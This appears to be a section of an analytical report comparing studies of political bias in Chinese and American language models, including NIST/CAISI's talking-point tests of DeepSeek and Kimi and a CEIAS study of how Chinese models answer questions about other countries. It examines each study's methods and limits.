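When the Chinese models were asked in Chinese, Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to people associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two models were also on opposite sides when the researchers compared support for the United States and Europe with support for China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu designs Wenxiaoyan for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete internationally.

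The way the models were accessed is another possible explanation. The researchers used Wenxiaoyan through Baidu's own service and Qwen through Together AI, an outside host. Baidu may add instructions or filters that Together AI does not. The researchers also used the Llama models through Together AI, while Google and xAI served their own models.

The evidence for these differences between companies is strong for the tested services, because language cannot explain the differences and each is based on a large number of people. The evidence is weaker for differences in the weights, or in how an independent reader would see the texts, since each model judged its own texts. Because of these differences, a national average also depends on which companies' models a study includes.

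### Chinese government narratives in CAISI's tests

Other researchers count specific claims in the text instead of rating its tone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has done this with several Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. It reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

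To produce such results, CAISI lists party talking points for each question, scores each answer by the percentage of them it agrees with, and averages the scores. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the finding as four times as many misleading responses, but CAISI counts talking points, and one response can contain several.

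The announcement gives a ratio without the percentages behind it, and a ratio of four could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. An error that adds the same number of points to every model's score also changes the ratio but not the difference. If the true scores are 8% and 2%, and the scoring wrongly adds two points to both, the difference is still six points, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

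NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reports that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI had expanded the set of questions since its September report, so comparing scores from the two reports would not show whether Chinese models had changed.

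NIST calls a high score "censorship", although the score measures state-aligned content, not missing answers. A refusal contains no talking points, so a model that often refused could score low and look uncensored. NIST does not say in either announcement how CAISI scored refusals, so Kimi's lower score in English could reflect less state-aligned content, more refusals, or both.

The latest test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* from May 2026, gives the clearest account of how CAISI accessed a model. CAISI ran the model's weights on cloud computers with the developer's recommended settings, which keeps DeepSeek's hosted filters out of the results. The announcements about the political tests don't describe how CAISI accessed the models. The V4 Pro evaluation covers only capability and cost, with nine benchmarks in fields such as software engineering and mathematics, so CAISI's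 political results concern models from 2025.

The tester, CAISI, also has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In the September announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This interest makes independent checks more important, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The announcements do not list the political questions or the talking points, so readers cannot check from the announcements alone whether the wording invites a particular answer or whether each talking point is false.

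The test also covers only one government's claims. A model that repeated misleading statements by the American government would score zero, so the results cannot show that American models are more truthful about politics in general or less influenced by their own government.

The claim that these DeepSeek models repeated more Chinese government narratives than the American models holds, since the comparisons by Waight and colleagues and by Messing support it. The announcement does not provide enough information to judge the figure of four times. Kimi's higher score in Chinese is valid for that model and set of questions, but it is a language effect, and American models show a similar one.

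### Answers about other countries

In most of these tests, Chinese models answer questions about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, covered 36 other countries and Taiwan. Its 40 questions per country ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and the government's position on international disputes. In April 2026, four Chinese models answered each question once in English and once in a machine translation into Chinese.

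Anthropic's Claude scored how far each answer strayed from the country in the question. A score of 0 meant that any mention of China was relevant, a score of 2 meant that content about China had displaced much of the answer, and a score of 3 meant that the answer barely dealt with the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then described China's development under the leadership of the Communist Party.

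In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers about countries other than Taiwan scored 2 or 3, which is just under 10%. The results below cover only the ten most sensitive topics:

| Model | Scored 2 or 3 in English | Scored 2 or 3 in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

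On the other 30 topics, the English rate was about 5%. Whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made no apparent difference, so the subject of the question seems to trigger the change.

Claude comes from an American company, but the scale limits how much its leanings can affect the scores, because judging whether an answer about Australia has turned into one about China takes less political judgment than deciding whether it is biased. The scale works less well for the question about each country's policy on Taiwan, where the models did worst. China is directly relevant to that question, and all 36 governments have diplomatic relations with Beijing, so an accurate answer may resemble the Chinese position. This question accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14% in English, since Qwen scored 2 or 3 on it for 86% of the countries.

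Frank asked about China and CEIAS asked about other countries, which may explain why Qwen's rate on the other topics was low even though Frank found that small Qwen models gave the most state-aligned answers in Chinese. When the question concerned Taiwan itself, 97.5% of Qwen's answers showed significant censorship by CEIAS's measure, including one about Taiwanese food that began with the statement that the island is part of China.

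CEIAS sent all its requests through the relay OpenRouter and acknowledges that the providers behind it may add their own system prompts or use altered versions of a model. It also sent the Chinese questions almost four weeks after the English ones, and a change of provider in between could have contributed to GLM-5's jump from 8% to 62%. But the rise in three of the four models makes a real effect of language more likely. Kimi also scored higher in Chinese in CAISI's test, which used a different method and an earlier release of the model.

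The experiment included no American models, so it cannot measure an origin gap. American models probably don't recite Chinese slogans when asked about Australia in English, but they might insert some when asked in Chinese, because the training text in that language makes them more favourable to Beijing. The results support the claim that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, as OpenRouter supplied them in April 2026, often replaced answers about other countries with Chinese government rhetoric, especially in Chinese. The claim does not extend to all Chinese models, because Qwen rarely did this outside the Taiwan question. CEIAS considers Chinese regulation the likely cause, but all four developers work under the same rules, so regulation alone cannot explain why their models differ so much.
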